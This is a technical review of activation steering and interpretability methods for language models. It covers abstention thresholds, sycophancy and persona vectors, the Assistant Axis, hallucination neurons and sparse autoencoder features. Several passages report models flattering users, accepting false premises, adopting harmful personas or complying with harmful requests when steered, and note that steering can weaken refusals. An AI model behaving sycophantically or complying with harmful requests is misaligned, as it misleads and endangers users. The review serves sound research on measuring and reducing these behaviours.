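Chat models sometimes decline to answer because they don't recognize the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of this recognition in Gemma 2 models. They asked about players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown subjects responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan".

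They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown subjects of each type. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. Editing the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

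Strengthening the same "unknown" feature can make the model decline questions it could answer. Gemma declined a question about a famous basketball player, partly because the edit reduced attention to the player's name in heads that normally retrieve facts about it. The edit therefore interferes with recall as well as making a refusal more likely. It was also large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

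Ferrando and colleagues separately searched for features that predict errors when the model does answer. In Gemma 2B, the best feature predicted them with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. They did not build a system that uses this feature to decide when to decline, or measure the feature's calibration.

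In March 2025, Anthropic's online research series, Transformer Circuits Thread, described a fuller circuit for declining to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known subjects and known answers suppress it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-subject features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers "Basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented athlete, little suppresses them, so the model declines.

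Interventions supported much of this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced uncertain words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer the Jordan question, and useful effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The experiments were case studies of individual prompts, so they give no error or refusal rates.

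One case shows that a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and suppressing them enough made it decline to answer. The model may likewise give the wrong answer "Sydney" instead of declining because it recognizes the name "Australia".

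Confidence in the answer itself is a more relevant signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) built steering vectors from the gap between a model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining. To test whether this internal signal affects the decision to answer, it compared how often the model abstained when steered toward high confidence, toward low confidence, and not at all.

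### Choosing a threshold

An operator can use software outside the model to control whether an answer is shown, shown with a warning or withheld. The software computes a score for each answer from a probe, semantic entropy or token probabilities, and compares it with a threshold. The operator should choose the threshold on graded questions that weren't used to build the score.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and gets 700 right. A probe gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.

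| Minimum score to answer | Answered | Wrong | Error among answered | Error among all | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 412 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 40 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 240 |
| 0.6 | 700 | 100 | 14.3% | 10.0% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 850 | 180 | 21.2% | 18.0% | 30 |
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |

An operator who tolerates a 10% error rate among answered questions would choose a threshold of 0.8, which withholds 240 right answers. The software could recover 140 of these by showing the 200 answers that score between 0.6 and 0.8 with a warning such as "probably, but please check". Below 0.6, two thirds of the answers are wrong, so declining makes more sense.

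The 8% is an estimate. With 500 answered questions, its 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the true rate could be slightly above 10%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best makes the estimate too optimistic, so the operator should check the chosen threshold on a new set of questions.

Conformal methods choose the threshold with a small correction for having seen a limited number of examples. To keep the error rate among all questions at or below $\epsilon$, the software raises the threshold until

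$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given} + 1}{n + 1} \leq \epsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of graded questions. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 gives 101/1,001, or 10.09%, which just misses a 10% target. The software has to raise the threshold slightly, until the model gives at most 99 wrong answers.

This guarantees that the chance of giving a wrong answer to a new question is at most 10%, averaged over the random choice of both the graded questions and the new one. The guarantee assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that the new question could just as well have been among the graded ones. This assumption fails if users start to ask harder questions. It can also fail if the operator changes the steering strength after choosing the threshold, because that changes the scores and answers.

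Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the error rate across all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers 70% of questions and gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, about one in seven of its answers is wrong. It could also meet the target by declining everything. The guarantee does not apply to each subject separately, so a system could make errors on 2% of questions about national capitals and 40% of those about rural districts and still meet the target overall.

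Huang describes two applications. Conformal abstention samples several answers, measures how similar they are, and declines to answer when they disagree too much. It needs only text from the model but, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats across samples. Conformal factuality splits a long draft into separate claims, scores each one and removes the least reliable. If a draft states that Canberra is Australia's capital and that it was founded in 1850, the method may keep the first claim and remove the second. Its guarantee depends on a reference judgment about which claims have support, so errors in that judgment carry over. It also doesn't ensure that the remaining text is informative.

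Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, another method Huang describes, builds declining into the choice of each token. It mixes the logits from three prompts, one that relies on memory, one that includes a document and one that asks the model to abstain:

$$z = w_m z_m + w_d z_d + (1 - w_m - w_d)\,z_a$$

If the model has little confidence in either its memory or the document, both weights $w_m$ and $w_d$ are small and the abstaining prompt has the most influence on the output. The weights measure confidence rather than correctness, so the output can still follow a document that contains a convincing error. Running several prompts also adds computation for every token.

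Before declining, the system could also let the model reason step by step or search for the answer.

### Training the effect into the weights

Scoring and steering every request adds work and requires software that can reach the model's activations. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, avoid this by training part of the model to reproduce the effect of steering. They sample ten answers to each question, then label the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They discard the rest, which would often include a question that the model answers with "Sydney" six times in ten and "Canberra" the other four.

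They then average the activations at the last token of the question in one layer, separately for known and unknown questions. With $v$ as the unknown average minus the known one, each activation $a$ gets a target:

$$t = a + \alpha v \;\;\text{(unknown)}, \qquad t = a - \alpha v \;\;\text{(known)}$$

Yang and colleagues train only the weights in that layer, to bring its output closer to these targets. Unlike a fixed steering vector, which has the same effect on every question, the trained layer can learn to favor answering questions the model knows and refusing those it doesn't. They report that it reduced false answers about as much as ordinary steering, without the same loss of accuracy on known questions.

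CASAL is not strictly an inference-time method because it changes the weights. After training, the model runs at its usual speed without probes, extra samples or access to activations. This saves a lot of computation compared with sampling ten answers per question, but little compared with adding one fixed vector, which requires almost none. As with a stored ITI vector, the operator can't switch the effect off for a single request. With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods that used 12,800, and its training needed about a thirtieth of the computation per token.

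The paper claims that CASAL does not cause excessive refusals, but its tables do not consistently support this. On PopQA, the share of unknown questions that the model answered wrongly fell from 74% to 23%, while accuracy on known questions fell from 91% to 84%. On TriviaQA, accuracy on known questions fell from 95.8% to 95.3% in one table and to 90.1% in another with the same baseline. The claim that false answers fell from 50.7% to 11.7% on a different dataset, EntityQA, is also doubtful because the baselines for false answers and accuracy are identical to those for a TriviaQA test set. Another table gives a different baseline accuracy for EntityQA.

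If the less favorable TriviaQA figures are representative, the benefit depends on how many of users' questions are known. The accuracy and refusal rates on known questions add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably counts only the questions that the model answered. On that reading, CASAL raises the rate of wrong answers on known questions from about 4% to 9% and lowers it on unknown questions from 51% to 32%. If half of 1,000 questions are known, wrong answers fall from about 273 to 206. If 900 are known, wrong answers rise from about 85 to 111, and the model also gives about 78 fewer right answers.

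## Steering tone, persona and agreement with the user

A sycophantic model may write that Sydney is Australia's capital because the user has just said so. If it can recall "Canberra", the fix only has to make it less inclined to agree, without supplying the name. Tone, length, format and persona are similar, because the operator wants much the same change for every question. A fixed steering vector therefore suits these uses better than it suits factual recall.

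### Making a contrast vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of texts that differ in one trait. For sycophancy, each pair could begin with a question in which the user states a wrong belief. One text continues with an answer that endorses the belief, the other with an answer that corrects it. The software runs the model on both, records an activation from each at the same layer, and averages the differences over all $N$ pairs:

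$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\bigr)$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ comes from the text with the trait and $a_i^{-}$ from the text without it. The software then adds $\alpha d$ during generation, with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the trait or a negative one to weaken it.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. In one pair, the agreeing answer gives (0.9, 0.7) and the correcting answer gives (0.3, 0.5). In another, they give (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5). The differences are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.2), so their average, $d$, is (0.6, 0). The differences in the second number might reflect answer length, and they cancel because neither kind of answer is consistently longer. If a user insists on the wrong answer, Sydney, and the activation is (0.8, 0.4), subtracting $d$ moves it to (0.2, 0.4), close to the correcting answers.

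Researchers differ on which tokens to use. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) averages over all the tokens of each answer in 100 pairs, then uses the resulting vector to make models more sycophantic to test a defence. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses the next-to-last token for its baseline contrast vector.

### From one pair of prompts to many

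Two lines of work established the approach in 2023. Turner and colleagues' activation addition took the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it at the start of another text. Zou and colleagues' representation engineering offered several ways to find directions for broad concepts such as honesty and emotion. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and that Turner and colleagues had tested it only on GPT-2 XL.

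Panickssery and colleagues made a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same two-option question but ended with different answer letters, so they differed by a single token. The researchers took the activations at that letter and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 chat models, with 50 new questions for each behaviour.

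Steering worked less well for sycophancy than the method's reputation suggests. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic option was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, so steering in either direction lowered it. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to oneself, the corresponding averages were 0.57, 0.45 and 0.83, so subtracting the vector lowered the probability and adding it raised it, as expected.

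Free-text answers moved in the expected direction, according to ratings by GPT-4. Adding the sycophancy vector made the 7-billion-parameter model praise a user's plan to eat only dessert, while subtracting it made the model explain that this would be unhealthy. The effects of fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice questions about sycophancy didn't carry over to free text, so steering had an advantage there. However, these results are from old models, and 50 questions are too few to establish a difference as small as 0.03.

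### Format and length

It is easier to check whether an answer is in lowercase or has at most three sentences than whether it is sycophantic. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made vectors for such easily checked requirements. They paired each request with a copy that also contained the instruction, then took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token. They tested the vectors on four models with up to nine billion parameters.

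For format requirements, the vector is more useful as an addition to a written instruction than as a replacement for one. With no instruction in the prompt, the models met about 10% of the requirements by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. Writing the instruction in the prompt raised it to 60–90%, and adding the vector as well gave a noticeable further gain in two of the four models.

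Length was easier to control. Phi-3's plot for the same film was 324 words long with the brevity vector at strength 0, 81 words at strength 20 and 23 words at strength 40. When prompts set a limit of one to five sentences, Phi-3 followed each limit more often with the vector than without it.

The method's successes and failures both follow from averaging over examples. When Stolfo and colleagues multiplied the vector for JSON, a structured data format, by the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens were opening brackets and the word "json". Favoring the same few tokens every time suits JSON formatting, though it is a problem for recalling capitals. The method fails when the requirement varies from one request to the next. A vector for "end with this exact sentence" contained no particular sentence, because each example had a different one.

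Steering also failed when used to forbid words. A vector made from prompts such as "do not use the word *step*" raised the forbidden word's logit, because it mainly represented the word itself. Stolfo and colleagues had to build a vector for including the word and subtract that instead. Operators have to test a vector's effect on the output because they can't infer it from the prompts used to make the vector.

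### Persona vectors and inventing facts

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced Anthropic's persona vectors, which apply the same method to character traits. The researcher writes prompts that induce a trait and prompts that suppress it, and the model answers questions under both. A second language model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations over all tokens in the remaining answers. The traits include sycophancy, "evil" and "hallucination" (the tendency to invent facts).

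*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini et al., 2026) used these vectors as a baseline. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. The first two columns of figures come from ordinary prompts, and the last two come from prompts that instructed the tested model to show the trait.

| Model and trait | Unchanged | Vector added | Unchanged, trait requested | Vector subtracted, trait requested |
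|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, inventing facts | 17.0 | 61.5 | 97.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 92.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inventing facts | 11.5 | 89.0 | 79.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 4.4 | 90.5 | 64.7 | 10.9 |

The vectors clearly influence both traits, but in Llama they didn't overcome a prompt that asked for the opposite. Perin and colleagues chose the strength and other settings that best increased a trait, then reversed the sign to suppress it, so settings chosen for suppression might have worked better. The test is also weak evidence about ordinary use, where the unchanged models hardly ever flattered the user and could improve mainly by inventing fewer facts.

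Steering adds no knowledge, so a lower fabrication score does not mean that the model recalls more facts. The natural counterpart to the fabrication trait is a method for declining to answer.

### Keeping the model in its assistant role

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but it can take on other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how far it has moved from its usual role. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of all fully played roles from the average for the model's normal answers. The difference, called the Assistant Axis, closely resembles the direction along which the roles differ most, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant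 end and bards and ghosts near the other.

In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but hardly predicted the change from one answer to the next. In one conversation, a user whose family was worried came to believe in a discovery about AI consciousness, and Qwen 3 32B replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Single-turn tests would miss this form of sycophancy because it builds up over many turns.

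Adding a vector to every answer would push the model even when it was already in its usual role. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum, in a method they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\bigl(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed position. If $\tau$ is 2, the method adds $0.8v$ to an activation at 1.2 to bring it up to 2, and leaves an activation at 3 unchanged. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the average for normal assistant answers, so the method also adjusts some answers that needed no correction. It had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

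Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona, without lowering scores on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping, Qwen hedged and no longer encouraged the user's belief. They chose the settings using the same prompts and benchmarks, so the 60% is probably somewhat too high. The conversations used simulated users, and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

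The minimum also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English versions. Two Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.89, so noise explains only a small part of the gap. The model's average normal state was above the English minimum in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages. Capping at that minimum would therefore alter ordinary answers in those 30 languages, most strongly in the ones with little training text.

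The direction transferred across languages better than the minimum did. In nine languages, steering toward the assistant end lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. Each language's own axis did significantly better than the English one at only one steering strength, by 1.8 percentage points. An operator with users in several languages could probably keep the English axis but should calibrate the minimum for each language. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no human had checked, which may most affect the results for less common languages.

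### Directions from a nonlinear predictor

A difference of averages detects a trait only if the trait changes the average. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) used Recursive Feature Machines, which can pick up less regular patterns. MIT News reported that the study appeared in *Science* under the later title *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

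The method first fits a nonlinear predictor $f$ that estimates from an activation $x$ whether a text shows the concept. It then measures how the estimate would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. This is the gradient $\nabla f$, and the method combines the gradients of all $n$ training examples in one matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

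The software then refits the predictor, using $M$ to weight distances between activations so that directions that mattered in the last round count for more. After several rounds, the direction with the largest weight in $M$ (its top eigenvector) becomes the concept vector. The software finds a vector this way for each layer, then adds the vectors at every layer and token during generation.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a concept is present when the first is either very high or very low. The gradients would be (1, 0) on one side and (−1, 0) on the other, so their average would be zero. Multiplying each gradient by itself removes the sign, so $M$ still identifies the first number as the one that matters. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) then chooses the sign that correlates positively with the concept. Neither sign would work for every activation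 here, because adding the vector would move low values away from the concept and subtracting it would move high values away. A nonlinear predictor can therefore detect patterns that a single added vector can't reliably produce.

Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They report steering models toward particular human and programming languages, Shakespearean English and invented answers, and succeeding with some concepts for which earlier contrast methods failed. The predictor can also learn from numerical labels, such as a product review's star rating, so an operator can steer toward a high or low score.

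### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Training-Free Task Vectors, the method of Perin and colleagues, start from contrast vectors but change the model's weights. A task vector normally means the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones. Perin and colleagues build a similar edit without fine-tuning. For a weight matrix $W$, usually the one that maps the attention heads' output into the residual stream, they compute

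$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha\,\bar s\,r^{\top}, \qquad r = \sum_i \text{sign}(\mu^{\top} v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i$$

Here $\bar s$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average input to the matrix. The $v_i$ are the main input directions of $W$, and the $\sigma_i$ measure how much $W$ scales each one. For an input $x$, the edit adds $\alpha (r \cdot x)\,\bar s$ to the output, so it always acts in the same direction, by an amount that depends on $x$.

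For example, if $W$ responds to two input directions with strengths 3 and 1 and the average input is (1, −1), then $r$ is (3, −1). The average input gets a push of $4\alpha$ toward the trait, and an input of (1, 1) gets $2\alpha$. An input of (0, 1) gets $-\alpha$, a push away from it. The method guarantees a push toward the trait for the average input but not for every token.

On prompts that requested the trait, the edit cut Llama's score for inventing facts from 97.5 to 1.9 and its sycophancy score from 92.1 to 14.6. Ordinary steering lowered them to 79.1 and 53.7. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed close to the unedited model's, although Qwen lost six points on mathematics with the edit against inventing facts. On TruthfulQA, the same kind of edit raised Llama's multiple-choice accuracy only from 37.6% to 39.2%. The large drop in invented facts therefore mostly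 reflects resistance to prompts that asked for them, rather than a comparable gain in factuality.

Perin and colleagues also compared the edit with steering at the same layer over a range of strengths, and found that the edited model kept more general knowledge for the same change in the trait. They attribute this to storing the intervention in the weights. But the formula implies that an operator could get the same output without changing $W$, by computing $r \cdot x$ for each token and adding the scaled vector. The advantage may therefore come from scaling the vector to the input, which an operator could do without editing the weights and could switch off for any request.

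### What counts as human preference

Researchers often describe steering as a way to align a model with human preferences, which can mean a trait that the researcher has chosen, a reward model's score or people's own ratings. Most of the work on tone and persona targets a chosen trait and uses a language model to judge the results. Lu and colleagues had a person check 200 of their judge's verdicts on harmfulness, and the person agreed with 91.6% of them. That supports the judge's accuracy but doesn't show that users would prefer the steered answers. The measures can also conflict. People sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them, so an intervention that reduces sycophancy could lower their ratings.

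A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers and gives a new answer a score. To steer toward that score, an operator can train a small network $V$ to predict from an activation what reward the finished answer will get, and then move the activation in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

$$h' = h + \eta\,\nabla_h V(h)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The direction can differ at every token, which a fixed contrast vector doesn't allow. A large step can also take the activation outside the range on which $V$ was trained, where a high prediction may correspond to a poor answer. The star-rating vectors of Beaglehole and colleagues are a simpler relative of this method, because they also use the gradients of a learned score but combine them into one direction per layer.

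Preference fine-tuning puts the same information into the weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model to earn a high score from the reward model, and direct preference optimization trains it on the choices without a separate reward model. Ostermann and colleagues point out that the first method requires a lot of human data and often changes the model's behaviour broadly. Steering by reward needs similar data to train the reward model. It avoids updating the main model but adds a gradient calculation for every token.

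The comparisons by Panickssery and Perin don't show which is better. Both used fine-tuning on examples of a chosen trait, and Panickssery applied the vectors to chat models that had already had preference training. A fair test would use the same reward model for both methods and have people rate the answers, because either method can exploit a reward model's mistakes. The test should also measure refusals of harmful requests, since the same technique can weaken them.

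### Where one vector fails

Traits often change together. The Llama edit against inventing facts also lowered the "evil" score from 95.4 to 26.2 and the sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6, but the edit against evil barely reduced invention, from 97.5 to 93.8. An operator may welcome less flattery, but the vector evidently affects more than the trait it is named after. It might represent a general willingness to obey the prompt that requested the trait. All three traits came from such prompts, so a proper check would measure them on ordinary questions and include other traits that no prompt had requested.

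Strong steering also damages the prose, which is why Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength of their vectors. Stolfo and colleagues found only small average losses in quality, but a few answers consisted of repeated or meaningless tokens. Steering can also distort the style. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end of the axis, both models began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

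Applying several vectors at once can lower accuracy much more than applying each one alone. In Perin's tests on Llama, the vectors against evil, hallucination and sycophancy changed accuracy on school mathematics problems by −2.2, +0.2 and −0.8 points when used separately. Using all three together lowered it by 22 points, from 77.1% to 55.0%. This may be partly because related vectors reinforce each other. The sum of three perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 1.7, but if each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the sum has a length of 2.4.

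Stolfo and colleagues avoided adding vectors at the same place because earlier attempts had mostly failed. They applied the vectors for format and length at different layers, and Phi-3 followed both kinds of instruction more often. Beaglehole and colleagues report that sums of their concept vectors worked, for example to produce dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. Perin's weight edits combined better than plain vectors in Llama, where mathematics accuracy with all three edits was 79.2%. In Qwen, however, the same combination lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 69.6%, so operators have to test combined interventions on the model they will use.

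## Editing neurons and learned features, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A contrast vector can change several traits at once, so researchers have also tried editing smaller parts of the model, either single neurons in the feed-forward layers or sparse autoencoder features. In the main benchmark for steering, a plain prompt controlled the text far better than autoencoder features did, even though these smaller edits look more precise.

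### Neurons behind a gap between groups

The work on social bias that Luo and Specia describe used integrated gap gradients, a method introduced in *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024). The researcher chooses a prompt that the model could complete with words for different demographic groups, such as "he" or "she" after "The nurse said that". The difference between the model's scores for the two words is the gap $g$. To measure one neuron's contribution, the software sets its activation to zero, raises it back to its original value $w$ in $m$ equal steps, and measures how fast the gap changes at each step:

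$$IG^2 = \frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\,w\right)$$

With many small steps, this sum comes close to $g(w) - g(0)$, which is how much the gap shrinks when the neuron is set to zero. If the gap is 0.30 with the neuron at its original value and 0.18 with it at zero, the neuron scores 0.12. Researchers then combine each neuron's scores over a set of prompts and select the neurons with the highest totals (*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026).

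The 2024 method sets the selected neurons to zero. The paper reports that this reduced bias, but notes that a subtler form of suppression might work better. Zeroing a neuron also removes its contribution to other tasks, so an operator has to test general ability separately. The method was developed on English BERT-type models, which fill in missing words. The result is early evidence that a few neurons can affect bias, but it does not show that the method works on today's chat models.

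Researchers could apply the same calculation to the gap between "Sydney" and "Canberra". But switching off a neuron that makes "Sydney" more likely could cause errors on other questions the model had answered correctly, as a fixed vector can.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons associated with hallucination in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. For each neuron, they measured the magnitude of its contribution at the answer tokens relative to that of the whole layer's output. They trained a logistic regression on these measurements, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights, fewer than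 one in a thousand, "H-Neurons".

On new TriviaQA answers, classifiers based on the selected neurons were 70–84% accurate, compared with 56–68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons. Most of the selected-neuron classifiers also detected made-up answers about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. Llama-3.1-8B's was an exception, with 43.1% accuracy compared with 50.6% using random neurons.

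To see what these neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up a right answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The effect was somewhat larger in the smaller models, and it did not always increase steadily with the factor. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety.

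Suppressing them might therefore help a model that writes "Sydney" because the user insists on it. But the same edit could make the model less likely to follow a passage that correctly names Canberra, since agreement with the passage counts as over-compliance in the test for misleading passages. Gao and colleagues consider simple suppression insufficient because it has to be balanced against helpfulness.

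A replication supports using these neurons to detect wrong answers but not to correct them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search in two models with four billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, nine neurons detected wrong TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.81. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to which neurons were selected. The significance test compared suppression with the unchanged model, not with the random control. The judge also counted refusals as wrong, so some of the drop may come from the model declining more often, which would fit the over-compliance account.

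The replication also casts doubt on whether these neurons are special. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that was not selected. The penalty used in the search tends to pick arbitrarily among correlated neurons, and Cavus and colleagues obtained noticeably different sets when they resampled the training data. Suppressing the selected neurons would leave the correlated ones active, which could explain why the effect was so small.

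### How autoencoder features work

The usual argument for sparse autoencoders is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as a much longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

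Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second counts the active features. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and a language model writes a label for what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

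To steer with a feature, an operator can raise its value by a fixed amount or clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp feature $f$ to $\alpha$, reconstruct the activation, and add back the part of $x$ that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Since the reconstruction is linear, these steps amount to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

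where $d_f$ is the feature's direction. If the feature has a value of 3 and the operator clamps it at 10, the software adds $7d_f$. If the feature is inactive, it adds $10d_f$. Clamping is thus ordinary steering with a strength that adapts to each token. The difference from a contrast vector lies in how researchers find the direction. SpARE's edits for choosing between a document and memory, and the edits to "known" and "unknown" entity features, use directions of this kind.

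Some researchers now question whether neurons mix unrelated functions as much as the argument for autoencoders assumes. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes preliminary audits by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. If that holds up, editing neurons directly may be worth reconsidering in large models, though changing a neuron with a clear main function may still not have a useful effect on the text.

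### Detecting a concept and producing it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which are active on certain words the model reads, from output features, which make the model more likely to write certain words. A feature that is active on "Canberra" may be an input feature that helps the model understand a sentence containing that word. Raising it would then make the model continue as if it had read "Canberra", without making it write the name.

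They tell the two apart with the logit lens. Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear in this list. For the output score, the software strongly raises the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and finds the listed token that now ranks highest. With $r$ as its rank, $p$ as its probability and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, the score is approximately

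$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

A feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for words such as "primary" and an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Steering with it at moderate strength made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess. Input features were mostly in the first half of the network and output features in the last third. Few features scored high on both measures, so a label based only on the passages that activate a feature is a poor guide to steering.

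### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with its alternatives in the chat versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters, at two layers of each. The 500 concepts for each layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come from Neuronpedia labels. A language model helped generate 144 training texts per concept, half of them containing the concept.

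In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept, and the method has to make it bring the concept in. A judge model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent recipe that mentions the bridge awkwardly might get 1 for the concept and 2 for the others, for a score of 1.5. The same recipe without the bridge gets 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions per concept, then scored the best strength on five other instructions.

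The table shows scores averaged over the two layers of each model. Detection is a separate test, measured by AUROC, of whether the method can recognise the concept in a text.

| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | – |
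| LoRA (small trained addition to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
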